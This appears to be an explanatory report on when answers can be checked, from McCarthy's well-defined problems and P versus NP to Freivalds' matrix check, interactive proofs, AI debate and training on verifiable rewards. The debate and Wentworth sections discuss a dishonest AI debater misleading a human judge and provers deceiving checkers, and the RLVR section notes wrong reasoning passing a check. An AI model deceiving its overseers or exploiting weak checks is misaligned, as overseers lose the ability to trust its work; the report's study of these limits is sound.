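# Verifying well-posed tasks and open-ended problems

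## What is a well-posed task, and what does verifying an answer mean?

A well-posed task comes with a test that can identify a correct answer. Logic puzzles, mathematical proofs and programs with a written specification are the usual examples. An ill-structured problem starts with its goal, options or test of success still undecided, as they tend to be in research, design, policy and much of ordinary life. Someone then has to formulate the problem by deciding what to solve, under which constraints, and what would count as success. Verification means checking an answer against a stated criterion, and computer scientists have asked since the 1950s which tasks allow it. The question now also matters commercially because AI developers train their models partly on answers that a program can check.

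Consider completing a Sudoku, designing a house, and being a good friend. What would show, in each case, that someone had done it well?

A solution to the Sudoku is correct if every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and the printed clues are unchanged. Verifying it takes 27 small checks and a comparison with the clues. A child who couldn't solve the puzzle can do this, and so can a few lines of code, without knowing how the solver found the answer.

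A house design is harder to verify. Some parts can be checked the same way, since an inspector can measure the stairs against the building code and the client can compare the bill with the budget. But a house can pass these checks and still be miserable to live in, and clients often can't state what they want until they have seen a drawing they dislike. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) uses house design as its example of a task that begins with no definite criterion for testing a proposed solution. Simon also mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which did not greatly disturb Wright but presumably did disturb the occupants.

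It is hard even to say what a test of friendship would measure. Anyone could list things a friend does, such as visiting the hospital, keeping a secret or telling an unwelcome truth, but a person who did them in order to pass a test would be a worse friend for it. Two friends also settle between them, over years, what they owe each other, and their friendship yields no finished product to assess. Friendship is a lived activity, meaning one whose worth lies partly in doing it and whose standards people work out along the way.

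### McCarthy's definition

The definition of a well-posed task given above follows John McCarthy, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, a paper that he wrote in the summer of 1952 and published in 1956. McCarthy, who went on to coin the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to know what it would take to design a machine that solves intellectual problems, and for that he needed to say what a problem is. He called a problem "well-defined" if there is a test that one can apply to a proposed solution. (Mathematicians use "well-posed" in an older sense, due to Jacques Hadamard, for problems whose solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data; here the term has McCarthy's sense, so a Sudoku with no solution, or with two, is still well-posed.)

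When the proposed solution is correct, the test must confirm this in a finite number of steps. For incorrect solutions, McCarthy allowed a strict version, in which the test must also report the failure in a finite number of steps, and a lenient version, in which it may run forever.

Some clear tasks allow only the lenient version. Suppose the task is to find an input on which a certain computer program eventually stops. The obvious test is to run the program on the proposed input. If the program stops, the input is right. If it is still running after a year, the input may be wrong or the program may be slow, and another year of running may not settle which. The Sudoku checker, by contrast, always finishes after its 27 checks.

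Since any such test is a mechanical procedure, a Turing machine can carry it out. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, a device that follows a fixed table of rules and has as much memory as it needs.) This let McCarthy restate problem solving as the inversion of a function. Number all the Turing machines, and write fₘ(n) for the output of machine number m when its input is the number n. A problem is then a pair (m, r), where m picks out the test and r is the result one wants from it, and solving the problem means finding an n such that

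fₘ(n) = r.

For a Sudoku, m is a checking program with the clues built in, r is the output "yes", and n is a completed grid written out as one long number.

If a problem of this kind has a solution, a machine can eventually find one by testing every n. The test may never finish on a wrong candidate, so the machine can't wait for one test to finish before starting the next. It runs a few steps of the test on some candidates, then runs a few more steps on those while adding new candidates, and keeps repeating this. If there is no solution, the search never ends, and no machine can recognise every such case.

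McCarthy recognized the limits of this method, which he compared to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. He also pointed out that such searches don't measure partial success, although knowing when you are close helps a great deal. For example, a test that returns only yes or no gives the same result for a Sudoku grid with two wrong digits as for one filled with sevens, even though the first is nearly correct.

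In his *Commentary on "The Inversion ..."* (1982), drafted for a reprint of the paper, he recalled that its methods worked backwards from the test and so used no common-sense facts or knowledge of the specific domain. "Even at the time the idea didn't seem promising," he wrote of the approach. He did not explicitly give the missing knowledge as the reason, but he made the remark right after describing it, and he added that he had spent most of his time then on methods that did involve knowledge of facts. He had been unable to make those methods definite enough in the summer of 1952, so he explored a more limited domain instead.

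A Sudoku with fifty empty squares has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. A person solving it considers only a tiny fraction of them because she knows, for example, that a 5 at the end of a row rules out a 5 anywhere else in that row. Someone who can only submit finished grids and learn whether they are correct can't use such rules to narrow the search.

The disappointment was therefore with a way of solving problems, and McCarthy kept the way of defining them. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which led to the workshop that launched the field, called a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Read literally, this is the strict version. McCarthy returned to the idea in the early 1960s in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, where he wrote that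 the criterion for accepting a proposed solution defines the problem, and that one can understand a problem completely without having any method of solving it.

McCarthy ended his 1956 paper by noting that some worthwhile problems fall outside its definition, in particular those whose answers are more or less satisfactory, with no way to decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Designing a house is usually a problem of this kind.

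### Verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier is any procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. The Sudoku checker, a building inspector and a scientific journal's referee are all verifiers. A specification is an explicit statement of what an answer must satisfy. It is formal if it is in a language that a machine can check. The rules printed above a newspaper Sudoku are an informal specification, and rewriting them in logical notation would make them formal.

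A verifier can pass a bad answer, which is a false acceptance, or fail a good one, which is a false rejection. For example, a Sudoku checker that tests rows and columns but not boxes is too weak, because it will accept a grid with two sevens in one box. If the checker instead compares each submission with a single printed solution, it is too narrow. When a puzzle has two solutions by mistake, it will reject the one that wasn't printed.

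Whether it is worse to accept a bad answer or reject a good one depends on the use. A parachute inspector should be willing to reject many sound parachutes, whereas someone skimming a thousand manuscripts for a neglected masterpiece should probably let some bad ones through to a second reader.

McCarthy's lenient test fits awkwardly into this vocabulary because it may never return a verdict on a wrong answer. In practice, people set a time limit and reject any answer the test hasn't confirmed by then. This is usually sensible, but it introduces errors into a test that had none, because it also rejects correct answers that take longer to confirm.

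### Verification and validation

Calling a verifier's verdict false assumes that we know what a good answer is, independently of the verifier. In Sudoku, the rules define a good answer. For most things people build, someone has to write the requirements first, and they may write the wrong ones.

Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. In *Validation vs. Verification*, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes verification as answering "Did we build the system correctly?" and validation as answering "Did we build the right system?"

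A bridge's specification might say that it must carry forty-tonne lorries. The engineers drive loaded lorries onto the bridge, measure how far the deck bends, and find it well within the limit, so the bridge passes verification. But if the people who needed a crossing live ten kilometres downstream, the bridge is in the wrong place, and no load test will reveal this. The fault is in the specification, and to find it someone has to compare the specification with what the people wanted.

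NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* lists the same techniques for both activities: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. The activities differ in what engineers compare the product with. In verification, they show that the product meets every approved requirement, each written as a "shall" statement. In validation, they ask whether the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment, under realistic conditions and with typical users. NASA notes elsewhere that customers are interested in this second question.

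The meaning of "validation" varies a little between professions. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguishes two senses: checking that the requirements properly represent the customer's need, and checking that the product satisfies the need when representative operators run it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2006 manual used the word only for checking that the requirements are correct and complete. That narrower sense applies best to tasks that don't involve machinery, so this report uses "validation" to mean checking that the stated criterion captures what was wanted.

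An often-cited example is a bridge near the city of Choluteca, Honduras, which a Japanese firm finished in 1998, the year of Hurricane Mitch. Between 25 and 31 October the city received 893 millimetres of rain, about three times its average for all of October. As the story usually goes, the new bridge came through almost unharmed while the river cut a new channel, leaving a sound bridge over dry ground. The bridge may have been damaged more than the story suggests. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which measured the floods, published a photograph of what appears to be the same bridge and described it as "remnants", adding that the design was meant to let floodwater through under the main span.

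Whichever account is right about the damage, a strong deck is of little use once the river has moved. The builders had chosen the site sensibly, since the river ran there at the time. A criterion that captures what people need one year can miss it the next. NASA advises its engineers to keep asking during design whether they are building the right product, while changes of direction are still affordable. The Choluteca case suggests that the answer can still change after delivery.

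### A right answer, a machine check, a cheap check

People who call a task "verifiable" may mean that it has a definite right answer, that a machine can check an answer, or that checking takes little effort. A Sudoku has all three properties, but it is a slightly misleading model for other tasks because they may lack some of them.

A question can have a definite right answer that nobody can check. Julius Caesar either ate breakfast on the morning of his death or he didn't, but the evidence is lost, and unless more turns up, neither a historian nor a program can verify an answer. For other questions, no information is missing, but a general mechanical check is still impossible. A given program, started on a given input, either stops or runs forever. A proof can settle which for many particular programs, but no single procedure can do so for all of them, and McCarthy called it quixotic to try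 to invent a debugging procedure that could do so infallibly.

A test that a machine could perform may still require too much computation to be practical. Chess is finite, so a computer could in principle confirm that a move is the best available by playing out every continuation to the end, but from an ordinary position there are far too many continuations for any real computer to do this. Simon's account of what gives a problem structure lists a mechanical test and a practicable amount of computation as separate conditions. He noted that chess programs must therefore choose the move that scores highest on some approximate measure, and in 1973 he could still describe their play as modest. Programs now beat every human champion, but outside endgames with a handful of pieces left, they still do so without verifying that their moves are the best.

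A joke is the opposite case. A comedian learns within two seconds, and for free, whether it has worked. But the audience is the verifier, and different audiences may disagree, so there is no definite right answer for a machine to check.

A machine can check answers to a task that has no right answer, but only in a sense. If a program accepts or rejects every submission, the question it settles has a definite answer, but that may not be the question anyone cared about. For example, a program can confirm that a eulogy is under 800 words and spells the dead man's name correctly, but his widow will judge it by other criteria.

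## When is checking an answer easier than finding one?

If a problem has only one right answer, anyone can check a proposed answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results. Another method of checking is worth having if it takes less work than that. To find out when it does, computer scientists compare how the work of checking and the work of solving grow as the problem gets larger.

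### Sudoku, P and NP

Sudoku also comes in larger sizes. A 16-by-16 grid has 48 rows, columns and boxes instead of the usual 27, and a 25-by-25 grid has 75. To check a finished grid, a program reads each cell three times, once each for its row, column and box. That makes 243 readings for the ordinary puzzle and 1,875 for the 25-by-25 one. The program also compares the grid with the clues.

The time needed to find the solution grows much faster than the time needed to check it. *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (Eppstein and Zhang, 2026) adapts a method that avoids trying every filling. For each digit, the method lists the sets of empty cells that the digit could legally occupy, then counts the ways of dividing the empty cells among the digits. This count shows whether a particular digit in a particular cell leads to a solution, so repeating the test cell by cell solves the puzzle. The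 time is 2 raised to the number of empty cells, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. For fifty empty cells, 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, far less than the 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible fillings, but each further empty cell can still double the work. A 16-by-16 puzzle with 100 clues has 156 empty cells, and 2¹⁵⁶ is about 9 × 10⁴⁶.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and most newspaper puzzles are far easier. Eppstein and Zhang note that simple deduction rules often solve them quickly. Backtracking, which means guessing a digit and changing it if it leads to a contradiction, also tends to work well, though nobody has a theory that explains why.

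P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can this grid be completed?" is in NP because a completed grid is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer the question in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate.

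Generalised Sudoku is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teaching with Sudoku, points out that this result concerns the family of ever larger grids. It doesn't apply to the 9-by-9 puzzle alone, which has a fixed size.

Nobody has proved that solving these problems must be slow. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved in November 2026. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but the claim that Sudoku takes exponential time to solve describes only the methods people have found so far. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that Sudoku takes exponential time, because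 some rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential.

Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* says that resolving whether P equals NP "in the right way" could break most online security and in effect solve the other six Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The right way is presumably a fast, practical method for solving NP-complete problems. Such a method would also find mathematical proofs of any reasonable length, because a computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line, which makes the proof a certificate. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would still show that P equals NP, but it would be too slow to threaten online security.

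The definition of NP promises certificates for "yes" and none for "no". Suppose a puzzle editor already has one solution to a large Sudoku and wants to know whether there is another. A second grid would settle the matter if one exists. If none exists, nobody knows a form of evidence that is always short, and according to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games and puzzles, deciding whether a second solution exists is itself NP-complete. The editor has the same puzzle and the same grid as the reader who wants to check a solution, but a much harder question. (For an ordinary 9-by-9 puzzle she can just run a solver again, with an instruction to differ from the known solution in as many cells as possible.)

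### Checking a matrix product

Checking an answer can take less work than finding it even for problems that computers solve routinely, such as multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If A and B are matrices with n rows and n columns each, every entry of their product AB is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the corresponding numbers in a column of B and adding the results. Computing AB this way takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in total, which is a billion when n = 1,000.

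In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds presented a way to check whether a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B without recomputing the product. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) describes the steps. The checker tosses a coin n times to get a random list r of zeros and ones, then multiplies B by r and A by the result, which gives A(Br). The checker also multiplies C by r and compares the two results. If C is the true product, they must agree, because A(Br) and (AB)r are always equal. Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, and each of these requires n² multiplications of numbers, so for n = 1,000 a round takes about three million.

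If C is wrong, a round catches the error at least half the time. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Once every coin toss except the one for position j is fixed, the i-th entry of Dr is some number s if that toss gives 0, and s + d if it gives 1. Since d isn't zero, s and s + d can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely outcomes exposes the error.

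A small example from Ji and colleagues shows why the tosses matter. Let A have rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). Their product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Suppose a memory fault swaps the product's columns, so the computer returns a matrix C with rows (6, 5) and (6, 7). An older checking scheme compares row and column totals with those of the true product. C passes because its rows still add up to 11 and 13, and both its columns still add up to 12. Freivalds' check draws from four possible lists.

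| Random list r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | accept |

Comparing row totals is the same as using the list (1, 1) every time, so repeating the test never reveals this particular fault. With fresh tosses in each round, an error that goes undetected in one round has at most an even chance of going undetected in the next. After 20 rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, only 6 percent of the billion. The check never rejects a correct product in exact arithmetic, but computers that round their numbers have to allow for small discrepancies.

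Drawing the random numbers from a larger set than 0 and 1 makes each round more reliable. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language-model computations run on someone else's computer, uses arithmetic with a finite set of numbers. If that set contains a billion numbers, a single round has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an error.

*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a situation in which it helps that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Alice needs the product of large matrices, but her computer is too weak to calculate it. She sends the matrices to Bob, who has a strong computer, and his answer comes back over a noisy line. Her computer can still check whether the answer is correct.

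Freivalds' check saves Alice no work if she only needs to multiply a matrix by a single list of numbers, because the multiplication and the check each take about n² steps, according to *Maverick*. For the product of two n × n matrices, twenty rounds of the check take 60n² multiplications and redoing the work takes n³, so checking at that level of confidence saves work only when n is above 60.

The saving also depends on randomness, because nobody has found a way to check every product in roughly n² steps without it. Bennett and colleagues call finding one a longstanding challenge. If Alice knows something about the likely errors, she may not need randomness. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016), for example, gives a deterministic method that finds and repairs a single wrong entry in about n² steps.

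Finally, as with Sudoku, part of the gap may exist because people haven't yet found the fastest way to solve the problem. For very large matrices, the best multiplication method that Bennett and colleagues cite takes about n raised to the power 2.37 steps, and mathematicians hope to bring the exponent down to 2. If they succeed, the time needed to multiply matrices will grow almost no faster than the time needed to check the answer, though checking could still be faster in practice.

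### Programs that no program can check

Some tasks can't be solved with any amount of computing time. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program, and the proof fits in a paragraph.

Suppose someone did write such a program, H, which always stops and correctly reports whether any given program would halt on any given input. We could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would halt if it received its own text as input. If H reports that P would halt, D loops forever. If H reports that P would run forever, D halts. When D receives its own text, it therefore loops forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

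Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs compute and holds for some programs but not others. Suppose a teacher wants a marking program that decides whether a student's program correctly squares every number it receives. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then squares the number it receives. The new program squares numbers correctly exactly when P halts on x, since otherwise it never reaches the squaring step. A perfect marking program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties of this kind.

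Rice's theorem rules out a marking program that is right about every possible program, but many checks remain possible. A program can check whether another program's text contains the word "delete", since that is a fact about the text. It can also check whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps. The teacher's marking program could still be right about every piece of homework she ever receives, because students rarely hand in programs that depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

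### Demanding a proof

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the halting problem to argue that verification is not easier than generation in general. NP consists by definition of problems whose answers are easy to check, and he argues that people who think about P and NP get used to the idea that checking is the easy part. The conjecture that P and NP differ compares checking with solving only for problems in NP, so it doesn't show that most problems have answers that are easy to check.

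His counterexample is the task of producing a program that halts. Anyone can do this with one line that prints "hello". But a verifier that correctly judges any given program would have to solve the halting problem.

Solving a problem again is a sure way to check an answer only when there is a single right answer. The product of two matrices is unique, so recomputing it always settles whether a proposed product C is correct. But infinitely many programs halt, so writing one that does doesn't show whether someone else's program halts.

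One reply in the discussion that followed was that the person who asked for the program can refuse to judge hard cases. If she receives a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts when it finds one, she can send it back and ask for another. More generally, she can require a proof with every program and reject any submission whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. The verifier then only has to check proofs, which is much easier. For example, given only a very large number, the known ways of telling whether it is a semiprime (a product of two primes) can be hopelessly slow. If whoever chose the number also supplies the two primes, a computer can quickly check that they are prime and that their product is the number.

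This policy accepts many false rejections to avoid false acceptances. That suits someone who needs one working program and doesn't care which, but not a bank that has to decide whether the software it has run for thirty years is safe. The bank can't send the software back and may find nobody able to write the proof.

Wentworth argued that checking becomes hard when someone may be trying to deceive the checker, or when a claim covers every possible input. An expert can show that a program has a security hole by demonstrating it, but no such demonstration can show that a program has none. The other side replied that if experts or AI systems can point out each hole convincingly, a careful buyer can rely on them to object. But the absence of an objection is good evidence only if the critics would have found any hole that existed, and other participants doubted that they would. Wentworth added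 that it would be hard to notice when even a correct criticism fails to convince, so having seen few such cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

The reply seems right about work that one can commission with a proof attached. This includes some software, since a proof that a program meets its formal specification is a certificate in this sense. Wentworth's point still holds for work without a proof. A checker can then reject the work, accept the risk, or question whoever produced it.

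### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who can ask questions can verify some claims that she couldn't verify by reading. Suppose a wine merchant says that two bottles taste different, but his customer can't tell them apart. She tosses a coin out of his sight, pours him a glass from one bottle or the other, and asks which it is. If the wines are indistinguishable, he can only guess. If he is right 20 times in a row, either he can taste a difference or he has had about one-in-a-million luck. The customer learns that the wines differ without tasting the difference herself.

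Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. The verifier has limited time and can make random choices, while the prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. In an acceptable protocol, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

Suppose an editor needs to know that her large Sudoku has exactly one solution, and a contractor with an enormous computer claims that it does. She first writes the rules as a formula in variables that are each 0 or 1, with one variable for every combination of a cell and a digit (729 for an ordinary grid). She then turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on every valid solution and 0 on every other setting of the variables. The number of solutions is the sum of this polynomial over all settings, which has far too many terms for her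 to add up.

She asks the contractor to leave the first variable free and sum over all the others. That gives a polynomial in one variable, g(x), which he can send in a short message. She checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the total he claimed. Then she picks a random number t and asks him to justify the value g(t), which is a sum of the same kind with one variable fewer. They repeat this until she has replaced every variable with a number. She then evaluates the original polynomial once at those numbers, by herself, and checks that the result matches the value given by his last one-variable polynomial.

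If the contractor's total is false, he has to send a false g in the first round, because the true one wouldn't add up to his total. But two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. With arithmetic modulo a very large prime, her random t will almost certainly fall where the false polynomial and the true one differ, and he then has to defend another false value in the next round. Unless he is very lucky, this goes on until her own calculation exposes him. As in Freivalds' check, the protection comes from a random choice he can't predict.

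Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A written strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could make, so it could be too long to read, but a polynomial number of questions is enough to check the claim.

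The contractor has to do a huge calculation for this, and real AI systems can't do unlimited computation. Their claims also usually can't be turned into polynomials. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a looser version called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge less capable than either decides who won.

Suppose two systems debate in front of a judge whether a 300-page contract allows the supplier to raise its prices. The first says it doesn't. The second cites clause 41, which permits an annual increase. The first replies that clause 7 overrides clause 41, and the second replies that clause 7 lapses after a year. The judge can decide after reading a few clauses, provided each system would have pointed out anything important that the other left out.

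Irving and his co-authors compared debate between two AI systems to a game in which the judge only has to recognise who has won at the end. In their idealised model, a judge working in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. If a single system offers evidence for its own answer, the same judge can settle only questions in NP.

The practical value of debate depends on how closely real debaters and judges match this ideal. The judge has to get the last small question right, and a persuasive debater may mislead her. The honest debater also has to find the flaw in the other side's argument. If the dishonest debater builds an argument of a thousand plausible steps, and neither side can tell which step is false, the honest debater can say only that the conclusion is wrong.

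Both methods also assume that the question is already fixed. The editor could write down what counts as a solution before the contractor said anything, and the judge could look up what the contract meant. Two systems debating which house a family should build have nothing comparable to settle the debate. The family might usefully learn from it that they care more about the garden than a third bedroom, but that would change the question the judge was supposed to decide.

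### Language models as verifiers

These results concern ideal checkers, but a language model asked to check an answer may not use the quick method even where one exists. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much such checking helps in practice. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. Three were synthetic: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. The others covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, and knowledge of the natural and social sciences. One model solved each problem, and another (or the same one) reasoned about the answer before labelling it correct or incorrect.

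The researchers scored each pair by its "verifier gain", which assumes that the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that the solver gets right unaided. If a solver is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, then 75 percent of accepted answers are right and the gain is 25 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has no gain, even though it would be 90 percent accurate with a solver that is right 90 percent of the time. When Lu and colleagues let 144 pairs of models retry up to ten times, the improvements followed the predicted gains closely.

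Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more readily the more the solver's answers resembled their own. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already did so while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 or 2 percent for the older families. This measure is crude, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. All of these models are much weaker than the best systems of 2026, so the sizes of the gains may be different for those systems.

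Sudoku, 3SAT and the two sets of mathematics problems were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, and had larger gains than the knowledge questions. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For example, a model that can't name the enzyme that breaks down lactose can't check someone else's answer either.

They use complexity theory to explain the puzzle results, writing that Sudoku and 3SAT require exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to verify, "whereas verifying a matrix product offers no such shortcut." Nobody has proved that solving these puzzles requires exponential time, and the test problems were too small to involve an exponential search in any practical sense. The Sudokus had only 12 empty cells, and the 3SAT formulas had at most eight variables, which allows no more than 256 combinations.

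The remark about matrices is wrong in general, since Freivalds' check is such a shortcut, but it is nearly right for the 4 by 4 matrices in the study. Multiplying two of those takes 64 multiplications. One round of Freivalds' check takes up to 48 and may miss an error half the time. With a second round, the check takes more work than multiplying the matrices again.

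## Why do AI systems improve fastest where answers can be checked, and does the gain spread?

While a buyer checks work once, when it arrives, an AI developer can run the same check automatically millions of times during training, rewarding the model for each of its attempts that passes. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable tasks: mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a win or loss.

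### How the training works

Suppose a training question asks what remainder 7¹⁰⁰ leaves on division by 5, and the developer has stored the answer, 1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because a language model picks each word partly by chance. A program finds the final number in each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model slightly, so that solutions that scored above the group's average become more likely and the rest less likely.

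A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sets the size of the adjustment by giving each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore scores 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure scores −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every word in the two passing solutions and lowers it for every word in the other six, in proportion to these scores. If only one attempt had passed, it would have scored about +2.65, because rarer successes get higher scores.

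If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Very hard questions are therefore nearly useless for training, even when their answers are easy to check. If the model solves a question 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

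The older method for open-ended conversation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the predictions of this "reward model" serve as the reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, RLVR's main advantage is that it has no reward model to make mistakes, and the only remaining way it can fail is if a wrong solution passes the check. But it can also fail if the checker doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unusual format, which trains the model to avoid that answer.

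Checking only the final number also leaves the reasoning unchecked. If one of the two passing solutions reached the right remainder by a mistaken argument, the algorithm reinforces that argument too. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two puzzles, each with a unique best solution that can be fully checked: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. The models' scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial rules of thumb rather than new ways of reasoning.

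Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or makes it more consistent at what it could already sometimes do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) favours the second view, at least for arithmetic, reporting that the training changed which answers models gave without reshaping their internal representations of reasoning errors. One test is to give the trained and untrained models many tries at each problem. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as the number of tries grows. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it hadn't caught up after 32 tries at each of 90 competition problems, though it might after a thousand.

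### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in direct proportion to how well people or programs can verify the results, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to a competition maths problem with an answer key and to a diet of only bison and broccoli, Wei's example of an idea that takes seconds to propose and years to test.

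| Property | Maths problem with a key | Bison and broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people weigh health against pleasure differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | No |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach the right number | No, since people differ and cheat |
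| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No, only right or wrong | Yes, by blood pressure for example |

Wei believes the law mainly because a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, as teachers do by writing an answer key and programmers do by writing tests.

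However, a task can seem easy to verify when only part of the result is easy to check. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that a photograph uploads, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will survive ten million visitors, so training on laypeople's verdicts wouldn't reward a model for either.

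Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account in November 2025, based on whether an AI system can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The first condition, which Wei's list lacks, rules out many tasks. A negotiator who insults the other side can't restart the meeting. She can practise against a simulated opponent, but she then learns what works on the simulation, which may not work on a person.

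An automatic score can be useful even if nobody trains the model on it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, uses language models to propose programs, runs and scores them automatically, and uses the best ones as starting points for the next proposals. Wei calls it a clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was to fit 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can confirm that the small hexagons don't overlap or stick out, and the size of the outer hexagon gives the score. A slightly better arrangement gets a slightly better score, which provides guidance that McCarthy's yes-or-no searches lacked.

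Wei points out that AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to a problem without harm. Normally, a model that does well only on the examples it has practised is disappointing, but someone who wants a tighter packing of 11 hexagons doesn't care whether the method that found it works for anything else. The score can show only that the packing beats the previous one, not that it is the best possible.

### Automation without a full specification

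A person can often recognise a good result without being able to say how to produce one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic argument on this. Older forms of automation required someone to spell out the task in detail. With AI agents, they argue, a task i can be automated safely if and only if

c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B.

Here c_A is the cost of the machine doing the task, w is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, c_H is the cost of a human verifying the result, and B is the most anyone will pay for verification. The condition does not include the cost of specifying the task, which could be infinite.

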